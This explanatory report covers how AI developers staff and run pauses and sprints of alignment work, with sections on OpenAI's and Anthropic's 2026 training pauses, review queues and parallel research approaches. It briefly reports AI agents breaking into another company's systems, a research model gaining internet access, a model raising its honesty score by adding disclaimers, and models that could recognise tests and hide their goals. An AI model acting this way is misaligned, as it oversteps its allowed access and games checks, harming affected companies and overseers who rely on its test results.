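OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run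 stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI mentions substantial engineering work but does not say how many people it reassigned. It strengthened the isolation of its research systems, extended its monitoring and began using alignment techniques in more stages of training. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. When OpenAI announced these changes, many research workloads had yet to move to the more secure systems, and safety and alignment workloads were to move first. The large run restarted on August 28, but on September 1 OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

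A two-week pause would be too short for a company to benefit from newcomers who need teaching. In the example with twenty experts, the team is furthest behind at the two-week mark. A pause this short suits work that existing specialists can start immediately.

OpenAI had also lost people who could have taught others. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists the head of safety systems, the former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams among recent departures. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July the company broke up its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Losing experts is especially harmful just before an expansion. If five of the twenty experts in the example left on the first day, the team would need six weeks instead of four to catch up with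 what all twenty would have produced alone.

In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This wider pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It ended on October 1, after 11 days, according to a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The company had AI agents search its research systems for weaknesses, fixed the ones they found and restricted internet access. The reports give no figures for staff moves. The security team doesn't need to teach agents that can already look for software flaws, which may help explain how the company did so much testing in 11 days.

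METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when it disclosed the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

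### Anthropic's staff moves in 2026

Anthropic reassigned staff months before it paused any training over the July incidents. In early April, it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and Anthropic reports that most had done so by early summer.

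This is the best public example of a large temporary transfer, and it took roughly two to three months. It probably went quickly because the work was close to what the engineers already did. They removed old systems, restricted access and made internal services check each other's identity, all of which an experienced engineer can learn from a colleague or a manual. But Anthropic later found that it had not paid enough attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the July incidents took place.

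After those incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and built a program that blocks suspicious actions during training. By August 31, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for a better version of the program. The company reports no separate transfer of staff for this pause, which did not involve the 150 product engineers.

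According to Axios, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued during the August pause that companies should take enough time to reach a reasonable safety standard instead of setting a fixed delay. Criteria for finishing are easier to write for security than for alignment, because a security team can check whether a computer still accepts connections it should block, but no comparable check shows that a model is aligned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

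Anthropic made its largest move towards alignment in the autumn. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment. He added that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

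These people know the models and the training systems well, so their ramp-up may take less than eight weeks on tasks such as repairing environments. For work that requires new threat models and methods, an eight-week ramp-up starting in early December would end in late January, when pretraining may already have started. The people who moved earlier have a better chance of affecting the next model. The later group will be more useful if Anthropic keeps them in their new jobs after the delay ends.

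By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was still revising its environments and pretraining data, and was about to test a rule that gives researchers more time with an unfamiliar model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will not use a new frontier model to improve its successors for 14 days after training. During that time, it can still use the model for safety and security research if it judges the model safe to use internally. Two weeks is several times what the auditing teams had, but Anthropic's investigation of the July incidents was still incomplete after a month. Amodei wants laws to require 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capabilities.

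Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on later training stages, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter argued that Anthropic is doing more than delaying, because it is also making other sacrifices, including the staff transfers. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic plans to postpone pretraining again if its safety and security work has not progressed far enough by January.

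## Coordinating teams with few senior alignment researchers

Even after ramping up, newcomers need someone to choose good questions for them and judge their results. A senior alignment researcher can do both without supervision. Every developer has only a few such people, so a company that adds several hundred staff to alignment has to decide how to use its senior researchers' time.

### How many senior researchers there are

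The most detailed public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It lists 67 active organizations that work on technical AI safety and estimates that they have the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The estimate for each organization is an intuitive guess based on its team page, LinkedIn and published work.

The true number is probably higher. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author's figures for past years had risen since a 2022 edition and suggested that the new total might be 50 to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people. The author replied that a change in method explains some of the increase. The count also leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time.

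*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in the newspaper Mint, reports a broader count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai. The firm searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles, and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It counted 119 at Anthropic, three times the other estimate, but it included fellows on temporary contracts and people who work on security or users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the figures too low and declined to give their own. Both counts predate Anthropic's staff moves in the autumn of 2026.

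Neither count separates senior researchers from the rest. If between a tenth and a fifth of these people are senior, the 604 would include roughly 60 to 120 seniors. Anthropic would have roughly 4 to 24, depending on which count is more accurate.

### Why judgment takes years to acquire

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. It concluded that a shortage of senior people who can supervise others keeps many organizations from growing, even when they have the money. The scarcest skill was research taste, the ability to pick promising directions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Interviewees also said that three-month fellowships are often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. A company that hoped to promote its best newcomers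 halfway through a six-month sprint would have at most three months to judge them.

Researchers acquire this taste by choosing a question and finding out much later whether it was a good choice. If that takes three months (an illustrative assumption), someone who leads one project at a time learns from two choices in a six-month sprint and from twelve in three years. Alignment may be slower to learn than other fields because, as Ryan Kidd of MATS notes in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), it has few results that settle who was right. Researchers therefore need their own threat model to tell whether their work still matters when AI systems change. Kidd adds that mentors know a great deal that they have never put into words.

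Long experience in another profession may not help much. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that thirteen interviewees, with an average of 15 years' experience, called moving into the field the most complicated career change they had made. But they came from law, policy and consulting as well as technology, so machine learning researchers might find the move easier.

Kidd argues that research leads are the main limit on how much alignment research can run in parallel, because it is much easier to train or hire people who carry out experiments. In his examples, Redwood Research shrank partly because it could not find or train enough research managers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hired five people during a long hiring freeze as soon as one new lead joined. His memo is a list of claims for discussion, and his organization, MATS, trains researchers, so it has an interest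 in showing that they are scarce. Still, the argument fits Soares's complaint that the best newcomers start their own research programs. If every program needs someone like that to lead it, a company can't run more good programs than it has leads.

### Recruiting senior researchers within weeks

Contracts are a smaller obstacle in California, where most leading American developers are based, because state law makes non-compete clauses void. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some staff in Britain to clauses of up to a year. In both places, people who change companies may not use their old employer's confidential findings, and a company that keeps its sprint secret can't tell candidates why they should hurry. If the government classified part of the work, new staff might also need a security clearance. In the United States, that commonly takes months, so some people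 would get theirs only after the sprint had ended.

Even a company offering high pay needs weeks to fill one post. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025 at a base salary of up to $555,000. On February 3, it announced that it had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). The announcement came five to nine weeks after the advertisement, and that doesn't count the time he needed to get up to speed.

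Andrea Vallone, who founded a safety research team at OpenAI, joined Anthropic's alignment team (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). She reports to Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. 苗 (2026) counts both among six senior safety leaders who left OpenAI within two years (*三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*).

A developer that persuaded 5 to 10% of the 60 to 120 seniors to join within two months would gain three to twelve people. The 5 to 10% is a guess, and recent moves make it look optimistic. Some of these people would come from organizations such as METR or Britain's AI Security Institute, which would then have fewer people to check the developer's work. A planner should assume that nearly all the seniors the sprint ever has will be there on the first day. The exception is if the US government imposes a pause on every American developer, because rival companies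 would then have less reason to keep their experts from each other.

### How many links a large team needs

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225. This is the arithmetic behind Brooks's point that larger teams spend more time communicating. If each pair needs ten minutes a week to stay informed, each person spends an hour and a half a week on this in the group of ten and more than eight hours in the group of fifty.

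Companies avoid this by dividing people into teams. Five teams of ten have 45 links each, and the five team leads have another ten links among themselves, so fifty people need 235 links instead of 1,225. An ordinary member again spends an hour and a half a week on communication, and a lead spends a little over two hours.

With 500 people in fifty teams, the leads form 1,225 pairs, and each lead spends almost ten hours a week keeping in touch with the others. Dividing the leads into five groups of ten, each with one head, adds a layer of management but cuts this to three hours. But a company with ten senior researchers can't give every team a senior lead, so most teams will have a lead who is good at organizing the work but must ask someone else whether a result is believable.

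When teams communicate only through their leads, findings spread slowly. Suppose the teams meet on Mondays and the leads on Thursdays. A researcher who discovers on a Tuesday that a popular test gives false results tells the lead six days later. The other leads hear about it that Thursday, and their teams hear the following Monday, 13 days after the discovery. If experiments take a week, every other team may have run the faulty test once or twice more by then.

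Details also get lost. If each of those three conversations passes on 90% of what matters, the last listener gets 73%. Leads tend to leave out what seems unimportant to them, such as a failed experiment or an odd, unexplained result that a researcher on another team might have recognized.

Without that information, teams repeat each other's work. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) describes how scientists who compete to be first keep their results to themselves and so test the same hypotheses many times. It proposes a shared record of every experiment's settings and intermediate results, with rewards for both the person who submits a result and the person who reproduces it. The paper does not test this proposal, but a company could set up a simple version within days, and its staff have less reason to hide results than competing scientists do. The record would let a researcher find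 another team's failed experiment without going through two leads, but only if people write down their failures and others take the time to look.

OpenAI had trouble coordinating safety work before any sprint. In the article that counts the company's departures, chief research officer Mark Chen is quoted as writing that this coordination had become harder than ever because OpenAI now trains models much faster and releases them at shorter intervals. Chen had just put all safety teams under a single vice president for research and safety.

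### Team size and new ideas

Some studies of published research suggest that large teams have fewer new ideas. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. It found that small teams produced more disruptive work on average, meaning work that later papers cited without also citing the earlier work it was based on. Large teams more often developed existing ideas. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) found that work was also less novel when only a small share of a team's members helped to lead it, even for the same person on teams of the same size.

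*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) argues that papers score lower simply because reference lists have become longer. In that analysis, the link between team size and disruption was very small, and it was positive above about eight authors. Scientists also choose team size to suit the problem, so splitting a team of fifty into ten teams of five would not necessarily lead to new ideas.

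These studies are weak evidence about a sprint, where much of the work is testing and repair. They still give a planner some reason to let a few small groups search for new methods without a large hierarchy above them. But smaller teams mean more separate projects, and senior researchers have to review each one.

### Review as a queue

Suppose that ten senior researchers can each review five projects a week, at about a day per review, so that together they have a capacity of 50. Each project sends the same senior a report every week and continues its work while it waits for an answer. The queueing model for experiments that wait for GPUs applies here too. With utilization as the share of capacity in use, the average time from submission to answer is

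review time / (1 − utilization)

This is twice the review time at 50% utilization, five times at 80% and twenty times at 95%. The table's last column uses a related formula for a single queue, where the next report goes to whichever senior is free.

| Projects | Utilization | Working days to an answer | Reports waiting or under review | Working days with one shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 2.5 | 15 | 1.0 |
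| 40 | 80% | 5 | 40 | 1.2 |
| 48 | 96% | 25 | 240 | 3.1 |

Going from 40 projects to 48 adds 20% more research but makes every answer take five times as long. A team that started in the wrong direction would work for five more weeks before finding out. If the company instead put 500 people into fifty teams with one project each, utilization would reach 100% and the queue would keep growing.

These are long-run averages. In a sprint that begins without a backlog, the queue for 48 projects would still be growing in week 26, when an answer would take a little over two weeks. With 30 or 40 projects, delays would come close to the table's values within the first few months.

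Teams could also stop work until they get an answer. This would keep the queue short, because a waiting team sends no new reports, but much of the staff would be idle at any time.

High utilization also leaves the senior researchers less time for their own research. Each has two days a week for it with 30 projects, but less than two hours with 48. If alignment needs the long, uninterrupted conceptual work that Soares describes, the company has taken its most capable people away from that work. It may be better to exempt one or two of them from all reviewing.

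### What happened when programmers doubled their output

The best evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes for the shared code and that a colleague normally reviews.

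By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company had also grown, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

The company avoided an endless review queue because people reviewed a smaller share of its pull requests. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

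He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, but they point out that this measure misses defects that show up late or make the code harder to maintain. The company was an unusually favorable case, with no limit on spending for AI tools. The main estimate is an increase by a factor of about 1.5, but developers decided for themselves when to start using the tools, so it is uncertain how much of the increase the tools caused. That uncertainty matters little here, because the reviewers had to deal with the extra work whatever its cause.

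*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally instead of pull requests, so a few very productive contributors may account for most of it.

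In a sprint, an overloaded review system may look healthy. If a planner measures only how long teams wait, seniors who approve reports without reading them closely will seem efficient, so a company should also track how often a review changes what a team does next. Ordinary software companies can usually reverse a bad change once it causes trouble, but the hidden failures that worry Kokotajlo might show up too late for that.

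### Ways to relieve the reviewers

The easiest remedy is to review reports on the critical path first. Suppose ten of the 48 projects are on it, divided evenly among the seniors. Those ten would get answers after about two days instead of 25, and the other 38 would wait 31 days instead of 25. Somebody would have to keep an up-to-date plan showing which projects are critical. Programmers rarely use AI to choose what to review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull request deserved their attention.

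A shared queue shortens everyone's wait because no report has to wait for a busy senior while another is free. With 48 projects, the average wait falls from 25 days to about three. But a senior who doesn't know a project has to read up on it first. If that makes reviews just 5% longer, the seniors can't keep up with 48 projects and the queue grows without limit. With 40 projects, reviews could take 10% longer and teams would still get an answer in under two days on average. Shared queues therefore suit routine evaluations better than projects that depend on months of context, and they work best when seniors have spare capacity.

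Standard reports save the reviewer's time. Each report might begin with the question, the result, the most likely way the result could be wrong, and the decision the team needs. If this shortens each review by 10%, then with 48 projects an answer comes after 6.6 days instead of 25, even with separate queues. If all reviews also took the same time, it would come in under four days. Writing the reports takes the teams some hours every week, which a company with hundreds of newcomers can spare. The greater danger is that teams will leave out a strange observation that a good researcher would want to hear about, because the fixed form has no place for it.

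Research managers can also save time by preparing meetings and following up on decisions. When MATS interviewed 31 people for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* in 2024, growing organizations with 10 to 30 staff gave people who manage and communicate as high a priority as people who run experiments. Former capabilities managers could do much of this work early in a sprint, without first developing research taste in alignment.

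Senior researchers can also ask narrower questions. Deciding whether a change makes the model more honest requires expert judgment at the end, but a team can check on its own whether the change halves the rate of cheating in twenty chosen environments without making the model refuse more harmless requests. The senior researcher then spends time at the start choosing the environments and limits. A narrow question also makes it easier to pass the test without achieving its purpose, as happened when Anthropic's model raised its honesty score by adding disclaimers.

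Less experienced researchers can take over some reviews entirely. If they decide on 16 of the 48 reports each week, teams wait less than three days for the seniors' answers on the other 32. But the less experienced reviewers will miss some errors. If one report in ten has a serious flaw and they overlook half of these flaws, they would approve about 21 flawed reports over 26 weeks. A senior who rechecks two of the 16 each week would find only an eighth of those flaws, but the company would learn whether it can trust the reviewers. Checking the work of AI agents raises the same problem on a larger scale.

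If none of this is enough, the company has to run fewer projects. Cutting from 48 to 40 shortens the wait for an answer from five weeks to one, and the people freed can join the remaining projects or build tools. Stopping a project in week 10 wastes what its team has learned, so the seniors should choose which projects to cut at the start, even though that is when they know least about which will succeed. If they drop the wrong eight, the sprint may lose the only approach that would have worked.

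## Running competing approaches at the same time

Uncertainty about which approach will work is the strongest reason to try several at once. A company that tries one at a time may spend half the sprint on the wrong one. Running them in parallel wastes only the effort put into those that fail, and effort is easier to spare than time during a sprint.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, made this argument for the US Air Force. The economist F. M. Scherer retells Nelson's 1961 example (Scherer, 2011, *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*). The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs, each with a 40% chance of being good. Building and flying a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million, and shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design then takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish, while a poor one takes another 50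 months and $100 million. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish one design, choosing a good one if there is any.

| Prototypes at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost, $ million | Expected months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90 | 58 |
| 2 | 64% | 88 | 51 |
| 3 | 78% | 91 | 46 |
| 4 | 87% | 96 | 44 |
| 5 | 92% | 104 | 42 |

The second prototype saves seven months and also saves money, because finishing a poor design is so expensive. Each additional prototype raises the cost and saves less time than the one before. If a month is worth $1 million to the Air Force, three prototypes are best.

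Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. If the Air Force builds a second or third prototype only when the previous one is poor, and stops after at most three, the expected cost falls to $80 million, but the expected time rises to 66 months. This plan is the cheapest but also the slowest, so it suits a university department better than a sprint.

Nelson's earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), recommends parallel projects especially where prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. In a sprint, the prototype is a fix tried on a small model, and the expensive part is retraining the large one. A company can therefore start with many approaches and cut them to one or two before retraining. In the work that led to nylon, DuPont similarly made 81 compounds in 1934 and developed five of them further.

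Scherer adds that researchers have more reason to work in sequence when they can learn from failures, and more reason to work in parallel when simultaneous projects help each other. Both conditions hold in alignment research. Ten approaches that start on the same day can share test models and data, but none can start with lessons from the first failure. A company could hold some people back for a second wave, as long as it still has time to finish.

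### Ten approaches with a 10% chance each

Suppose a company runs ten approaches, each with a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the chance of at least one success is 65%. Five approaches would give 41% and twenty would give 88%.

RAND's researchers concluded that extra attempts add little beyond three or four, but that depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. At Nelson's figure of 40% per attempt, three attempts give a 78% chance that at least one succeeds, while at 10% it takes about fifteen attempts to reach the same chance.

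Approaches are rarely independent. Several may rely on the same assumption, for example that a model's written reasoning reflects how it decides, or that a deliberately misaligned test model resembles one that became misaligned by accident. In the table, each approach still has a 10% chance of success on its own. The odds that the assumptions hold are invented.

| How the ten approaches are related | Chance that at least one works |
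|---|---|
| Independent | 65% |
| Two groups of five, each relying on its own assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true | 56% |
| All rely on one assumption with a 50% chance | 45% |
| All rely on one assumption with a 20% chance | 20% |
| All succeed or fail together | 10% |

If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, adding ten more of the same kind raises the chance of success only from 45% to 49%. Moving five of the original ten to a different assumption raises it from 45% to 56% without adding anyone.

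*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this kind of overlap by comparing seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail. The paper is about defense in depth, in which a developer gives one system several protections in case some fail. The extra protections add nothing if they all fail under the same conditions, and similar reasoning applies to parallel research approaches. A planner could make such a comparison for the sprint's approaches in a day or two and use it to decide which of two similar teams should try something else.

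The 65% also depends on every approach being able to finish in time. If each needs nine months and the sprint lasts six, the chance of success is zero, however many approaches the company runs. This could happen if leading researchers do not stack, as Soares claims, and every research program takes decades. Some of his critics reply that programs differ and a new one may pay off quickly. If half of each approach's 10% chance falls within the six months, ten independent approaches have a 40% chance of at least one success. If only a tenth of it does, that drops to 10%. A planner should therefore estimate each approach's chance of working by the deadline, which may be far lower than its chance of ever working.

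### When one result is worth far more than the others

Some successes are worth much more than others, which the discussion so far has ignored. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all profits in the samples he studied. He also simulated sets of 100 payoffs with a similarly lopsided distribution. The average payoff was about $7,000, but the best in each set averaged about $335,000, nearly half of the set's total.

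More attempts help most when results are this unequal. If the quality of results follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of ten attempts averages 123 and the best of a hundred only 138. Under a power law, the chance of a result better than x is proportional to x^−α, and the best of n attempts grows roughly as n^(1/α) when α > 1. With α = 1.1, ten times as many attempts make the best result about eight times as good. If the quality of alignment ideas follows a power law, a company may gain from having leading researchers who each insist on their own direction.

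Nobody has measured how unequal the results of alignment research are. An exceptional result also matters less in a sprint than in business, because once a method makes a model trustworthy enough to continue the research, a method ten times better adds little to the sprint itself. Random attempts also repeat each other. In Scherer's simulation of 100 random attempts at 100 payoffs, about 36 attempts hit a payoff that an earlier one had already found.

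### The Manhattan Project

Nelson used the atomic bomb as an example of parallel research. In May 1942, the American authorities were considering five ways to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. They expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the program's scientific leaders, wrote that the methods looked equally promising but that unforeseen delays might separate them by six months or a year. He wrote that anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

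Conant was right to distrust early rankings. Centrifuges were among the favorites at the end of 1941, but the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942. Four of the five routes reached production. The whole project cost about $2 billion at the time.

The project also overlapped steps that are normally done in sequence. General Leslie Groves, who directed it, had plants designed and built while scientists were still doing the research behind them. In October 1942, the scientists could estimate how much material a bomb needed only to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

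At the Los Alamos laboratory, most of the work went into a gun design, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. A smaller group worked on a backup design, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core. In April 1944, the laboratory received its first reactor-made plutonium, which split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples from a particle accelerator. A plutonium gun would therefore have gone off too early and fizzled. More physicists could not have measured this sooner, because they had to wait for the reactor to produce the plutonium.

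By July 1944, the scientists were sure of the result, and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, moved most of its resources to implosion, the backup, within two weeks. The first test succeeded on July 16, 1945. The backup probably saved months, but solving its remaining problems still took a year, twice as long as a six-month sprint.

The project instead ended up combining its methods of separating the useful kind of uranium. It had treated them as rivals, but by the spring of 1944 none of them enriched the uranium enough. Oppenheimer then suggested adding a method the project had rejected earlier and feeding its slightly enriched product into the other plants. Groves gave the builders 90 days to finish the new plant. By the spring of 1945, uranium was passing through three processes in sequence.

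Lenfle concludes that running approaches in parallel lets managers combine them, add new ones and move people between them, as well as pick a winner. Combining them was easy in this case because every process made the same substance at different levels of enrichment. Repairs to a model may be harder to combine.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the program supported six vaccines of three types. Two delivered genetic instructions as messenger RNA, two used a harmless carrier virus, and two contained purified proteins. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Much of this paid for manufacturing and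 doses.

Officials chose only candidates that could enter large trials between July and November 2020 and give results by mid-2021, which ruled out in advance the possibility that every approach would take too long for the program. The first two vaccines received emergency authorization in December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. Both used messenger RNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before. Of the six vaccines, only the two protein vaccines were of a proven type, and in January 2021 they were the least advanced, so a government that had backed only that type would have waited longer.

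The vaccine companies began large trials before the small ones had ended, and some ran animal studies alongside human trials. One took three weeks instead of the usual six months to review its data before moving to a large trial. Most also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccine worked, so a failure would have wasted the doses.

Other steps took as long as usual. Every company first tested its vaccine on a small number of people. For the first two vaccines, the doses were three or four weeks apart, and the analyses covered about two months after the second dose. Adding volunteers could produce a clear result sooner, but side effects that appear six weeks after vaccination would still take six weeks to observe.

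Money did not remove every limit on manufacturing either. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first ones available by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month.

Both programs relied heavily on earlier science. The Manhattan Project could build on the discovery of fission and on published work showing that a chain reaction was possible in principle. Each vaccine company had worked with its type of vaccine before, and one of them could draw on more than ten earlier animal safety studies. All six vaccines also trained the immune system to recognize the same part of the virus, its spike protein, so all six might have failed if that had been a poor target.

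### Telling success from failure in alignment

Both programs could test whether they had succeeded. The test bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, and the first two vaccines prevented about 95% of cases in their trials. Alignment has no comparable test for whether a model is trustworthy, and no theory as well established as nuclear physics was in 1942. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares the person-years that went into past technologies and gives one person's guess that alignment is 10 to 20% done. Even a field twice as far along would have less to build on than the vaccine companies had.

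*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to check, so the research could produce results that look convincing but contain critical errors. The paper is about research by AI agents, but it says humans would likely miss these errors too.

Parallel effort makes this worse, because running more approaches also produces more false successes. Suppose a company runs ten independent approaches, each with a 10% chance of working. Its final test passes every approach that works, but also 20% of those that don't. There is a 96% chance that at least one approach passes, but one picked at random from those that pass has only a 36% chance of working. The company's overall chance of choosing a working approach is therefore 34%, compared with 65% if the test were perfect.

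Running twenty approaches instead of ten would raise the chance of selecting one that works only from 34% to 36%. With the original ten, a test that passed 5% of failing approaches instead of 20% would raise it to 55%. Beyond a certain number of approaches, an additional team is more useful building better tests than trying another idea.

Parts of a sprint do have clear criteria. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce these failures while largely preserving the model's abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A company that can measure a failure this way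 can try dozens of approaches to reducing it and keep the best.

This answers the objection for faults that show up in testing. A lower score on a deception benchmark is weaker evidence if the model is capable enough to recognize the test and hide its goals. For that problem, it would be better to assign people to a few approaches with different assumptions, and to a strong team that looks for flaws in the results, than to dozens of approaches with one weak test.

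### When to drop an approach

A company should drop an approach once its remaining steps would take longer than the time left. In the 26-week plan, retraining the large model, red-teaming and validation take 13 weeks, so an approach that hasn't produced a fix that works on small models by week 13 cannot help in this sprint, however promising it looks. The people working on it can prepare for red-teaming during the six weeks of retraining.

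Before that date, the company should move people between approaches if doing so would raise its overall chance of success. Suppose one approach has fallen to a 2% chance of success and an independent one has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 21.6%. The company should move the first team to the second approach if that would raise the second approach's chance to 25%, but not if it would raise it only to 21%.

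These chances are guesses, and teams tend to be optimistic about their own work. At the start, the company and each team should agree on a result the team must show by a certain week, such as halving the rate of cheating on tests the team has not seen. If the team misses it, someone outside the team should re-estimate its chances. A poor early ranking is not enough reason to stop an approach, as the changing favorites of 1942 show.

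Oppenheimer also prepared for the possibility that dropping the plutonium gun was a mistake. In July 1944, he stopped the work on purifying plutonium for it, but for the next month he kept the essential people and equipment available so that a restart would be delayed by no more than a month. A company can do the same by saving the data, code and model checkpoints, and by keeping one or two people who know the work available. In a six-month sprint, the delay should be no more than a week or two.

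## Using AI systems as additional researchers

A company with more promising approaches than people to pursue them can give some of the work to automated researchers, which are AI agents that plan, run and report research tasks with limited human help. Once one copy has the right instructions and files, the company can start many more without the weeks of ramp-up that human newcomers need. Trammell thinks this could bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once. How much calendar time this saves depends on what the agents do better than people.

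### More copies, faster work and better judgment

More copies add parallel effort. A hundred agents can write a hundred variants of a training method, search thousands of transcripts for bad behavior or analyze many results at once. This makes each round of experiments larger, but the round ends sooner only if the agents can divide its slowest part. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. A main agent gives tasks to helpers and waits for their reports, so the critical path consists of its own steps plus those of the slowest helper in each batch. Suppose the main agent takes 10 steps and sends out four helpers at once, where three need 5 steps each and the fourth needs 25. The job contains 50 steps of work but takes as long as 35 steps done in sequence. More helpers would save no time unless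 they could take over part of the 25-step task.

AI agents can shorten serial time by thinking faster than people and working around the clock. If a training run ends at six on a Friday evening and a researcher looks at the result at nine on Monday, the project loses 63 hours. An agent could analyze the result and start the next run that evening. This saves time whenever the project would otherwise wait for a person to read, write code or come back to work, but it doesn't shorten the training runs themselves.

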